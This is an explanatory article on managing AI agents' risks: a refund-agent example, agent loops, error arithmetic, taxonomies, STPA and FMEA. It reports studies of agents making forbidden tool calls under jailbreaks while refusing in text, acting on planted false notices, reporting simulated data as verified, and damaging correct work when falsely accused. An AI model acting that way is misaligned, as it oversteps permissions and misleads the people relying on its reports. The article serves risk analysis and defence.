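# Risk management for AI agents: wrong targets, stale information, excess permissions and inappropriate tool use

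## What is an AI agent, and what does managing its risks involve?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so the text it writes can change files, make payments or send emails. The model by itself is a trained system that turns text or images into text. Companies turn it into an agent by connecting it to data, programs and credentials (the keys and passwords that give one piece of software access to another). They use agents to write code, process invoices and answer customers. Managing an agent's risks means identifying the harmful actions it could take, judging how likely and serious they are, reducing the risks, and monitoring those that remain.

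The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead gives common features in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.0, January 2026): an agent plans and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. By that standard, agents existed before language models, and some still follow fixed rules. The framework focuses on agents built around a language model.

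In an invented example, a subscription company runs a customer-service agent with five tools, which let it search for customers, read their accounts, cancel subscriptions, issue refunds and send email. The cancellation tool has two settings, one that stops the next renewal and one that closes the account and deletes its data. A support employee types "cancel Alex Chen's renewal and refund the last payment". Nobody approves the agent's steps, though staff can read its log afterwards. This is the loosest of the four degrees of human involvement that IMDA describes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, includes a similar scenario in which one agent sorts support tickets and other agents handle billing and refunds.

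### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the loop that runs Codex, the company's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the values it needs. The harness sends this prompt to the model, which produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, meaning a single use of one tool with the values filled in. The harness, not the model, carries out the call, then adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

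For Alex Chen, a run without mishap would look like this:

1. The harness assembles the prompt from the company's instructions, the five tool descriptions and the employee's request.
2. The model requests a search for "Alex Chen". The harness runs it and appends the result, a single customer number.
3. The model requests the account with that number. The result shows a plan that renews on 1 November and a payment of £40 on 1 October.
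4. The model requests a cancellation, with the setting that stops the renewal. The subscription system confirms it.
5. The model requests a refund of £40 to the same customer number. The payment system confirms it.
6. The model requests an email to the customer, and the harness sends it.
7. The model returns a message to the employee that the work is done, and the loop ends.

Steps 4 to 6 changed things outside the conversation. Bolin makes the same point about Codex, whose main output is often the code it edits rather than its closing message. An employee who reads only the closing message has just the model's description of the work, and that description would probably be much the same if the money had gone to someone else.

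Information can also become outdated or get lost after the agent reads it. Codex adds each result to the end of the prompt without changing the earlier part. If the account changes a minute after step 3, the agent won't have the new details unless it reads the account again. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The agent then works from this condensed history, and a detail such as one digit of a customer number may be lost if the condensing went badly.

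### Four parts of an agent

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, writes an agent as a set of four parts:

$$A = (M, T, E, P)$$

$M$ is the language model and $T$ the set of tools. $E$ is the execution environment, meaning the machine or container in which the tools run, together with whatever lies within reach there. $P$ is the authority and privileges that the agent holds. For the subscription company, $T$ is the five tools, $E$ is a server that stores the payment system's key, and $P$ is everything that this key and the agent's other credentials permit. (Goel's $E$ is narrower than an agent's *environment* in the general sense, which takes in everything the agent reads from or acts on: data, tools, credentials, other software and people.)

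Tools and privileges are easy to confuse. $T$ includes the agent's refund tool, while $P$ determines whose payments it can refund and up to what amount. The company could limit refunds to the last payment on one account without changing the list of tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a related distinction between access and authorisation, since a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything the agent could do there.

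Goel assumes agents that are "benign but fallible", and locates the security risk where $P$ exceeds the minimum a task requires and the excess carries over into tool calls. A small experiment supports treating the parts separately. Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 a job that required only reading and writing files. The agent used the command shell, a far more powerful tool, in four of ten runs. After Goel restricted the tool list, it used the shell in none, though it completed the job in six runs instead of seven. In another task, the execution environment held secret keys. The agent exposed them in all ten runs, and in none after Goel removed them. The first fix changed $T$ and the second changed $E$, while the model stayed the same. As Goel acknowledges, ten runs of one model on synthetic tasks cannot show how often such things happen in companies, but they do show that the same model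 can be more or less dangerous depending on its tools and environment.

The four parts leave out instructions and memory, which IMDA also lists, and *autonomy*, the degree to which an agent decides for itself when and how to act. IMDA separates autonomy from the range of actions open to the agent. Two agents with identical tools and privileges differ in autonomy if only one has to wait for a person's approval before each refund. It is simplest to count memory as part of what the agent reads, since an old note can mislead it in the same way as an old record.

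### Four ways to spoil the task

In the run above, every record was unique and current, and the agent picked the right setting. A *failure source* is a condition that can lead to a harmful action, and four of them could occur in this example even without an attacker.

- Two customers have the name Alex Chen, and the agent cancels and refunds the wrong one (a *wrong-entity action*).
- A colleague has already refunded the payment since the agent read the account, and the agent refunds it again (*stale information*).
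- The agent can refund any customer any amount, so a slip that turns £40 into £4,000 goes straight through (*excess permissions*).
- The agent picks the setting that closes the account, and deletes Alex Chen's data instead of stopping the renewal (*inappropriate tool use*).

Excess permissions differ from the other three risks because they affect how much damage an error does, rather than causing the error. This is also why the four risks combine so readily. For example, an agent that mistakes one customer for another can lose more money if it is also allowed to refund any amount.

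### The vocabulary of risk

Most of the terms come from product safety and general risk management. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. The agent's power to move money is a hazard in this sense. A failure source is closer to what ISO's *Risk management* (2018) calls a risk source, an element that can give rise to risk alone or in combination with others. Hazards and failure sources overlap, and an overly broad credential can reasonably be called both.

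For AI agents, *harm* needs a wider definition than the one in the ISO/IEC guide, which covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. A mistaken refund doesn't fit easily into that list. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards includes economic loss and adverse effects on businesses in its *Risk Lexicon* (2021), and notes that harm can extend to the failure to deliver a benefit. This definition suits agents much better because it covers a case where the wrong Alex Chen loses a subscription, the right one pays for another month, and the company loses money.

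ISO/IEC defines *risk* as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the *severity* of that harm. ISO's general standard defines it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. The narrower definition is the useful one for an agent's errors. *Likelihood* is the chance of something happening, and ISO allows it to be a measured frequency or a considered judgement.

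ISO/IEC break the probability of harm down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month, and in 1% of them the name belongs to more than one customer. Suppose it picks the wrong customer in 5% of those cases, and staff catch two in five of the mistakes before they do any damage. The expected number of harmful mistakes per month is

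$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.6 = 3.$$

At £40 each, that is £120. ISO/IEC ask only for a "combination" of probability and severity, which need not be their product. The looser word is useful because a deleted account every few years might cost the same on average as frequent wrong refunds. The company can reclaim or write off the refunds, but it may never recover the deleted data.

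A *control* is a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and it can act on any number in the calculation. If the company required a customer number with every request, and ambiguous requests fell from 1% to 0.1%, the expected mistakes would fall from three a month to between three and four a year. Holding refunds for a day would give staff longer to catch an error. A cap on refunds would reduce the severity of mistakes but not their number. Removing the account-closing setting from the tool would eliminate that hazard, an approach ISO/IEC call inherently safe design. ISO also cautions that controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume. For example, employees might copy the customer number from the wrong line.

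*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after controls are applied. OpenAI uses a related term, *effective blast radius*, for how widespread and severe the harm could still be with controls in force. Residual risk also includes how likely that harm is. An agent's privileges limit the severity of harm but determine much less about its likelihood. For example, an agent with a £40 refund limit can still cancel the wrong person's subscription, and how often it does so depends on the customer records and the search tool. The claim in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce therefore applies more to severity than to likelihood.

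### The cycle of managing risk

Risk management repeats four activities. Identification lists the hazards and sources of failure, and for an agent it has to cover data, tools and credentials as well as the model. Assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk and compares the result with the *tolerable risk*, the level that people accept in a given context. Treatment adds or changes controls for any risk above that level. The risk is then assessed again, because ISO/IEC call for reducing it until it is tolerable. Monitoring checks whether the agent in use behaves as the assessment assumed. Many organisations keep the results in a *risk register*, a list of risks with their likelihood, severity, controls and owner. For example, the company's register might list refunds sent to the wrong customer because two customers share a name, with a likelihood of three a month, a cost of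 £40 each, a required customer number as the control, and the head of customer service as the owner.

The order is less strict than it sounds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides the same work into four functions, govern, map, measure and manage, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns that the actions under them are not necessarily a sequence of steps. (NIST is revising the framework.)

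No standard sets the tolerable level of risk either. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) leaves that to organisations, subject to law and the norms of their sector, and argues that trying to eliminate all negative risk can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and resources are limited. So the subscription company has to decide how many wrong cancellations a year it will accept. Customers bear part of the harm but usually take no part in that decision, which is one reason NIST wants providers to document residual risks and inform users about them.

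Monitoring matters more for agents than the cycle suggests. NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, and IMDA recommends a gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring because nobody can anticipate every risk. An assessment also goes out of date when the agent changes. OpenAI advises a new review whenever an agent gains new tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, and replacing the model should surely count too. If the subscription company later adds a sixth tool that changes customers' bank details, its figure of £40 per mistake no longer holds.

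## How do an agent's risks differ from those of a model on its own?

A model without tools can do harm only when somebody uses its output. If an employee asks a chatbot when Alex Chen's subscription renews and gets the wrong date, the employee can look up the account and ignore the answer. An agent that makes the same mistake may already have cancelled the subscription by the time anyone notices, and someone then has to try to undo it. People often act on a chatbot's wrong answers without checking them, but they do have the chance to check. With an agent, nobody has that chance unless the company requires a person to review its actions first.

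### From answers to actions

An agent can do damage with a tool call partway through a task even if its final response looks harmless. Earlier safety filters mostly classified the last message of a conversation, so they could miss such damage. *AgentDoG* (2026), a diagnostic tool from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, examines the whole sequence of actions and results.

An agent's changes also remain after its run ends. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which stays in the conversation, a wrong cancellation stays in the database, where other staff and programs treat it as fact. Goel gives the example of an agent that edits a configuration file, which later alters a live system. Other people and programs also change the same records while the agent works, as when a colleague refunds Alex Chen before the agent does.

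An agent acts with delegated authority, so a payment system processes a refund the agent issues by mistake just as it would an intended one. Delegation can also give people access they don't have themselves. In one of Goel's scenarios, employees who cannot open a code repository ask the company's agent to fetch files from it, and the agent does so with its own, wider access, even though every tool works as designed. A model on its own can reveal only what its training or prompt contains.

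Chatbots read other people's writing too, when a user pastes in a document. An agent chooses much of its own reading, from search results to logs and messages from other agents, and often nobody else looks at this material before the agent acts on it. *AgentDoG* counts outdated, incomplete or noisy information as a source of harm even when nobody intends any. (Attackers can exploit the same dependence.)

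An agent's errors carry over from one step to the next. If it picks the wrong customer number from its first search, every later read, cancellation, refund and email will involve the wrong person, even though each call is correct for that number. A model in a conversation can also build on an early mistake, but the user sees each reply and can object.

Finally, some actions are irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting an account. Others can be undone only for a while. For example, a company may be unable to recover a refund once the customer has spent it. An agent may therefore notice its own error too late to undo it.

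### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance that all $n$ succeed is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}) = p^n.$$

An agent that is 98% reliable at each step has a 67% chance of completing 20 steps without an error ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$) and a 13% chance of completing 100. If $p$ is the reliability of each step, the chance falls to one half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, which is 34 steps at 98% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. So halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that an agent can complete half the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this by breaking a task into the smallest possible pieces, which makes each step more reliable. An even chance of completing a million steps would require fewer than one error per million.

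The assumption that steps fail independently is doubtful, though. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls it a "useful null model", not a confirmed law, and suggests that runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of runs start from a bad record and every step in them has an even chance of failing, while nothing ever goes wrong in the other 96%. The average step still succeeds 98% of the time, but now 96% of runs finish without an error. The runs that fail have about ten wrong steps each, compared with an average of 1.2 if steps failed independently.

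If an agent's success rate averages 98% per step on a 20-step task, its success rate for the whole task can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no run contains more than one error, and 98% if every failed run fails at all 20 steps. A company that knows only its agent's average reliability per step therefore doesn't know how often whole tasks will succeed.

One error can also make the next more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. If 98% is the reliability of a step when all earlier steps were correct, self-conditioning adds more wrong steps after the first error but leaves the 67% unchanged, because a run with one error has already failed. The paper estimates, from a manual reading of failed runs, that something like this occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld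 (household tasks in text). It notes that judging whether a step in such tasks was correct is subjective.

An agent can reduce this risk by correcting its own errors. If it catches and fully corrects half of them before they matter, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of completing 20 steps without an uncorrected error rises to 82%. If it corrects nine in ten, that chance rises to 96%.

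*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced how errors entered and spread in recorded runs, and found little evidence of successful repair. In 68 runs, or 72%, something in the record contradicted the error before its symptom appeared, but the agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent, for example, noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents replanned, retried or otherwise responded in 34 runs, but no response completely removed the faulty state. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. Because the study worked back from visible symptoms, it probably missed errors that agents had repaired early, so its figures can't be used as the repair rate in the calculation above.

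### Does good behaviour in conversation carry over to action?

Developers train and test models' refusals mostly on text. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) examined whether those refusals hold when a model has tools. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for data that the models should not fetch, such as patient records. Five of the seven scenarios in each field used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training. The tools were mock-ups, and fixed rules determined which calls were forbidden.

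All six models sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final message. When the instructions told the model to verify that each action was authorised, this still happened in 219 runs (about 5%). When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals (211 of 266) accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored refusal only on the message that followed the last tool call, so a model counted as refusing may already have fetched forbidden data, seen what it was and declined to pass it on. The call was still a breach. Their headline safety rates are also easy to misread, because Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs under neutral instructions but called no tools at all in 74%. In runs where they did use a tool, the six models each avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the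 time. These figures are low partly because, in most fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared a chatbot with a tool-using agent and also found refusals alongside prohibited calls. It distinguishes between unsafe advice, attempted calls that are blocked, and calls that change something. *Mind the GAP* is mainly about attempted calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave models three versions of each harmful request, one as a chat prompt and two with tools. The models refused 44% to 76% of the chat prompts but often complied with the same requests in the versions with tools.

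Some refusals carry over from chatbots to agents. In tests reported by *AgentAlign* (2025), models without extra safety training refused between 58% and 96% of harmful requests that involved tools. Most of those requests sought information and came from existing chatbot tests, so refusal may transfer best when a request still looks like a question.

Most of an agent's work involves no harmful request, and the evidence about that work concerns competence. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 656 tasks in fields such as customer service, finance and healthcare, and presented 100 of them in two ways. In one version, the agent received all the evidence and a proposed action, and judged whether to allow the action. In the other, it had to find the evidence and take the action itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 judged 95% to 99% of the proposals correctly but completed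 only 28% to 52% of the same tasks.

The proposed actions in that comparison were all valid, so the agents only had to approve them (they did reject all 24 invalid ones in a separate check). This makes the comparison weak evidence that agents know what to do and fail to do it. Lin and colleagues then ran a balanced version with valid proposals, invalid ones and ones that lacked evidence, and supplied the proposed action in both conditions. The gap shrank to between 5 and 22 percentage points in most setups. It reversed in one setup, where GLM-5.2 scored 74% when it only judged and 84% when it looked up the evidence itself.

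Much of the original gap therefore probably came from collecting evidence and constructing the action. The detailed results support this. Across ten combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agents that attempted a single action did so before completing the required checks in 37% to 67% of runs. When they acted after completing the checks, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. These aren't rates of actual harm, because an unchecked refund counts as a failure even if it was correct. *ACCORD* (2026) describes similar behavior in GPT-5-mini, which would find the right document but write code for the format it assumed, without reading the document.

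### Agents that trust what they read

An agent can also read the relevant information and still go wrong because it believes a false claim. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) calls this an evidence-grounding defect. The agent treats a claim it has come across as reason enough to act, doesn't check it against available, current evidence, and does the wrong thing as a result.

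In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to an address. The agent comes across a notice that the address is out of date, with an instruction to use a newer one. The notice is false and the old address still works, but the agent sends the report to the new address and tells the user the task is done.

The benchmark, EnvTrustBench, contains 55 such cases from 11 scenarios, including billing, backups and database changes. Each has a correct path, a false path and a way for the agent to tell which is correct. Sheng and colleagues ran every case five times on 14 combinations of model and harness. The agents took the false path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83%. The rate ranged from 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw.

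Sheng and colleagues warn against reading these stress-test results as failure rates in real use. Every case contains a misleading claim, whereas most records that a company's agent reads are presumably correct. The software that generated the cases also used earlier results to design later cases, which may have favoured claims that fool agents. The benchmark still shows that many current agents fail to make a check they could have made.

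Missing evidence is also a risk. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 tasks. Agents still acted in 66 runs, roughly half of the total, and in 65 of those they had queried the tool that should have returned the record. Oddly, they acted much less often when the requester assured them that someone had checked the missing record and found it satisfactory.

### A test for where a failure comes from

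When an agent fails, the cause may be the model, the environment or both. One way to find out is to rerun the task with a different model in the same environment, then with the original model in a changed environment. Everything else has to stay the same, including the instructions and the harness. Each version needs several runs because a model can act differently on identical input.

An agent can fail because of its environment even when its model is flawless. For example, if Alex Chen paid £14 but a clerk entered £40, the agent would refund £40. Any other competent model would do the same, but correcting the record would fix the refund.

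Now suppose the record is right but two customers are called Alex Chen, and the original model always uses the first search result. A second model prompts the employee to choose whenever a search returns more than one person.

| | The request gives only a name | The request gives a customer number |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | May cancel the wrong subscription | Cancels the right one |
| **Second model** | Asks, then cancels the right one | Cancels the right one |

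The error occurs only when the original model and the bare name are combined, so changing either one prevents it. There is no sensible way to divide the cause between them, such as 60% to one and 40% to the other. The company can choose whichever change is cheaper or more reliable.

The test depends on a good choice of replacement model. If the second model also took the first result, the failure would seem to come entirely from the environment, even though the two models share a weakness. Trying several models helps, though they could all have the same weakness.

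*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) kept the agent loop fixed and gave agents accurate evidence, misleading evidence or none. Agents did worse with misleading evidence than with none. EnvTrustBench tested three models in each of the same three harnesses. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, with average failure rates ranging from 81% to 95% across models and from 85% to 90% across harnesses.

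The harness can still make a large difference in particular cases. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in 67% of runs in Codex and 89% in OpenClaw. Lin and colleagues found that a later Qwen model had similar overall success in two harnesses, but that the outcome differed on 134 of 570 tasks. A company that replaces its model and harness together won't know which one caused a change in results.

### Will better models remove the problem?

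The differences between models suggest that an agent's surroundings may be dangerous only because today's models are careless, and that better models will stop making these mistakes. EnvTrustBench offers some support, since every case included a way to discover the truth. In the database-migration scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the false path in none of its 25 runs, while three other models in the same harness took it in 60% to 100% of theirs. In the run that Sheng and colleagues inspected, Claude read a downloaded script, recognised that running it would overwrite the migration decision, and checked the current records first. Better models should also help with long tasks, because even small gains in reliability per step compound over many steps.

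An agent cannot detect some errors from anything it sees. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent but call for different actions. The agent's choice can depend only on what it has seen, so it will behave the same way in both, or with the same probabilities if its choices involve randomness. An agent that always acts correctly in one situation will therefore act incorrectly in the other.

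For instance, suppose an account shows a £40 payment and no refund. In one out of 200 such cases, a colleague has already repaid the customer by a bank transfer that the system doesn't record. An agent that always issues the refund will be wrong 0.5% of the time. If the agent can only refund or refuse, and nothing distinguishes these cases from the rest, no model can do better.

An agent can often ask for information it lacks. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests this with 365 tasks in which someone falsely accuses an agent of a mistake and the agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter. The safe response is to leave the work as it is and request the missing evidence, but agents often damaged correct work instead. Better models could surely avoid some of this damage by recognising what they don't know.

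However, because the 200 accounts look the same, the agent would have to ask the employee about all of them to prevent one mistaken refund, and the employee might not know about the transfer either. General caution is also not enough. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 families of tasks and found no system that consistently completed authorised work while reliably blocking hidden harm.

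Better models could prevent most of the errors measured in these experiments, because the agents usually had the evidence or could have obtained it, and some models used it much better than others. But even a better model is limited by what the records contain. Until the subscription company starts recording the bank transfers, it could keep replacing its model and still refund some customers twice.

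## How are the risks of an agent's surroundings identified before deployment?

The subscription company in the last example could discover the unrecorded bank transfers before it deploys an agent, because they do not depend on the model. Someone would only have to ask the finance staff how they repay customers. Methods for identifying an agent's risks mostly help a team think of such questions in time.

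### The inventory

The work starts with a list of what the agent can read, change and send. The list also records whose credentials the agent uses, who else changes the same data, and which actions nobody can undo. For the refund agent, it might look like this, with invented details:

| Tool | What it can do | Access it uses | Who else changes the data | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
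| Search | Read every customer's name and number | Shared staff account | Sales staff, customers | Nothing to undo |
| Read account | Read plans, payments and addresses | Shared staff account | Billing software, support staff | Nothing to undo |
| Cancel | Stop a renewal, or close an account and delete its data | Shared staff account | Customers, through the website | A stopped renewal, yes; deleted data, no |
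| Refund | Pay any customer any amount | Payment system's key | Finance staff, who sometimes use bank transfers instead | Only if the customer returns the money |
| Email | Send any text to any address | Company mailbox | Nobody | No |

A team can't complete this table from the tool descriptions alone, because a credential often permits more than the tool using it can do. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, a guide from a company that sells login software, describes an agent that has only a calendar tool but connects with a token for the user's full Google account. The inventory should record everything the token gives access to.

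Some of this information could come with the tools themselves. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose labels for what a tool can do (such as read-only or read-write), how confidential its data is, and whether its output is verified. They would make these labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP has only a few annotations, all optional. If a label is "unsure", the software could ask the user before going ahead. The three proposed labels don't cover reversibility or other people's changes, but the scheme accepts any label, so a company could add labels for both. The company would still have to trust whoever wrote the labels, which is easier with its own tools than with tools from an open market.

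Tools also need checking in combination, because actions that are harmless separately can leak private information together. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Five tools give 20 ordered pairs to consider, and for the refund agent the riskiest pair is probably reading an account and then sending an email.

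### Taxonomies as checklists

Once the inventory is done, a team can compare it with published lists of agent risks. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents one designed for this purpose, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. The framework is organised partly by what an agent can do, because many tools do the same job and one tool can do several. The refund agent's capabilities would include business transactions, official communication and tool use.

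In ARC, a risk originates in an element of the system, such as a capability or a component. It occurs because the agent fails, someone manipulates the agent, or a tool or resource malfunctions, and it leads to a hazard, such as a data breach. The draft register lists 46 risks with suggested controls. A company scores each relevant risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and must treat any that reach its threshold on both. For an imaginary coding agent, Khoo and colleagues score the deletion of database tables 3 for impact, because the app isn't yet in real use, and 4 for likelihood, because agents have done this before. The company's threshold is 3, so it must treat this risk.

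ARC has entries for overly permissive roles and for choosing or using a tool incorrectly. It mentions outdated information only as a problem with websites, although a customer database can be out of date too. It has no entry for acting on the wrong record, and the closest is probably the one on vague instructions. Financial loss is not one of its nine hazard categories, though the entry on unauthorised transactions mentions it.

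A framework from the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera sorts risks by their impact and by the part of the system involved. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) rate tool selection errors and wrong parameters as low impact, and the compromise of an agent's permissions as high. They list neither stale data nor confused records. Their examples of a wrong parameter are an incorrect number of values and a value outside the valid range, which don't cover the use of the other Alex Chen's customer number, since that number is valid. The low rating is also hard to apply in general, because a wrong parameter could send £4,000 instead of £40. Ghosh and colleagues also want teams to consider how far damage could spread, which should surely override the rating for a whole category.

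*AgentDoG* classifies risks by where they come from, how the agent fails and what harm results. The four classes of source are the user's input, what the agent observes in its environment, external entities such as tools, and the agent's own internal failures. Outdated information comes under observation, while wrong parameters and over-privileged actions are classed as ways of failing. This works well for diagnosing a recorded run, which is what *AgentDoG* is for. Before deployment, a company also needs to find permissions that the agent has never used, which don't show up in any run.

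OWASP, an open-source community for software security, published its own list of agent risks in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries and gives a real example for six. Most entries concern attacks, such as hidden instructions that hijack an agent's goal or poison its memory, but accidents also fit under some. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the tool misuse entry includes misuse caused by ambiguous prompts or excess privileges. Auth0 adds that the entry on identity and privilege abuse covers changes that happen after a program checks something and before it acts.

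| Failure source | Khoo and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues | *AgentDoG* | OWASP (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong entity** | No entry; nearest is vague instructions | No entry; nearest is wrong parameters | Wrong parameters, as a way of failing | No entry |
| **Stale information** | Outdated websites only | No entry | Outdated observations, as a source | Partly, under identity and privilege abuse |
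| **Excess permissions** | Overly permissive roles | Compromised permissions, high impact | Over-privileged action, as a way of failing | Identity and privilege abuse |
| **Inappropriate tool use** | Incorrect selection or misuse | Selection errors, low impact | Both a source and a way of failing | Tool misuse |

A company could work through all four lists and still overlook the risk that an agent will confuse two customers who share a name. This is probably because much of the work on agent risks grew out of computer security, where people look for intruders before mistakes.

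The lists also don't measure how often failures happen. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support, but this support shows that a failure is possible, not how common it is. The filter would also exclude risks that nobody has written about yet. The incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite don't give a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many agents ran without an incident. The order of a top ten reflects the judgement of its contributors (more than 100, according to OWASP), so a company can't conclude from it that its own agent will misuse tools more often than it exceeds its privileges.

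### STPA: when is an action unsafe?

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can find risks that aren't on any list. It came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and engineers use it in fields such as aviation. They look for accidents that arise from how the parts of a system interact, including accidents in which no part breaks. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the early steps, and the last is to work out what could cause each unsafe action. For the refund agent, the analysis would go as follows:

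1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a customer losing data or the company losing money, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. The employee instructs the agent, and the agent commands the subscription, payment and email systems. Finance staff also command the payment system.
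3. It goes through each command and asks when that command would be unsafe.
4. It works out how each unsafe command could come about.

For step 3, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) gives four types of unsafe control action. Applied to the refund command, they suggest the following:

- **Provided when it shouldn't be.** The agent refunds the wrong customer, or refunds a payment that finance has already returned.
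- **Not provided when it should be.** The agent emails Alex Chen that the money is on its way but never issues the refund.
- **Too early or too late.** The agent refunds a payment before it has cleared, so the company returns money it never received.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long.** The payment goes through but the confirmation doesn't arrive, so the agent keeps repeating the refund.

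Step 4 depends on what STPA calls the *process model*, the controller's picture of the thing it controls. A controller that works exactly as designed can still issue an unsafe command if this picture is wrong. The refund agent's picture consists mostly of the text in its prompt. That text may describe the wrong Alex Chen, be out of date because a colleague has just issued the refund, or lack something that no system records, such as the bank transfers. The agent may also be wrong about the command itself, for example if it mistakes the setting that closes the account for the one that stops the renewal.

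Wrong-entity actions, stale information and many cases of inappropriate tool use are therefore errors in the agent's picture of its surroundings. Excess permissions are a separate problem, because an agent can have an accurate picture and still have far too much access. They determine which unsafe commands are possible. The team will find them in step 2 if it draws every command the credentials allow, not just those the task needs.

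Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA for their calendar agent. They began with the people affected, including meeting attendees who never use the agent, and asked what each of them values. Users value privacy and attendees value timely notice, so leaks and late messages both count as losses. From these losses they derived requirements, and then rules precise enough for software outside the model to enforce. One rule requires the agent to send a single email to every attendee directly after each change to an event. Another keeps event details from people who aren't attending.

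The rules were tested with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is stronger evidence than a set of test runs, which would cover only some of the sequences. But the test used a formal description of an agent, not a running one, and the guarantee holds only if the data is labelled correctly.

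*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for safety analysis. The hazards identified in the paper include an unlogged model call, a set of standing rules that changes between runs, and a report that goes out by email while errors remain unresolved. These hazards are all in the software around the model, so replacing the model would not remove them.

STPA takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios that might lead to them. The refund agent has five tools, which at the same rate would give 20 unsafe actions and 80 scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) analyses a system whose language models call other software. It uses a longer checklist for each action and reports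 that language models worked through it effectively. People then have to review the results. A model could easily suggest that a colleague might refund the same payment, but its suggestions can't take into account that this company's finance staff use bank transfers unless somebody supplies that information.

### FMEA and the risk register

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) includes a ranking, unlike STPA, which produces a long unranked list. In FMEA, a team takes each part of a system, or each step of a process, and asks how it can fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts FMEA with methods that start from an unwanted event and work backwards.

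*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI systems, including agents. The failures it lists include tool timeouts, changes to a tool's interface and changes in the documents a system retrieves. For each failure, a team records typical causes, signals that would reveal it and possible controls. The paper also includes human causes, such as staff who trust the software too much or don't know whom to alert.

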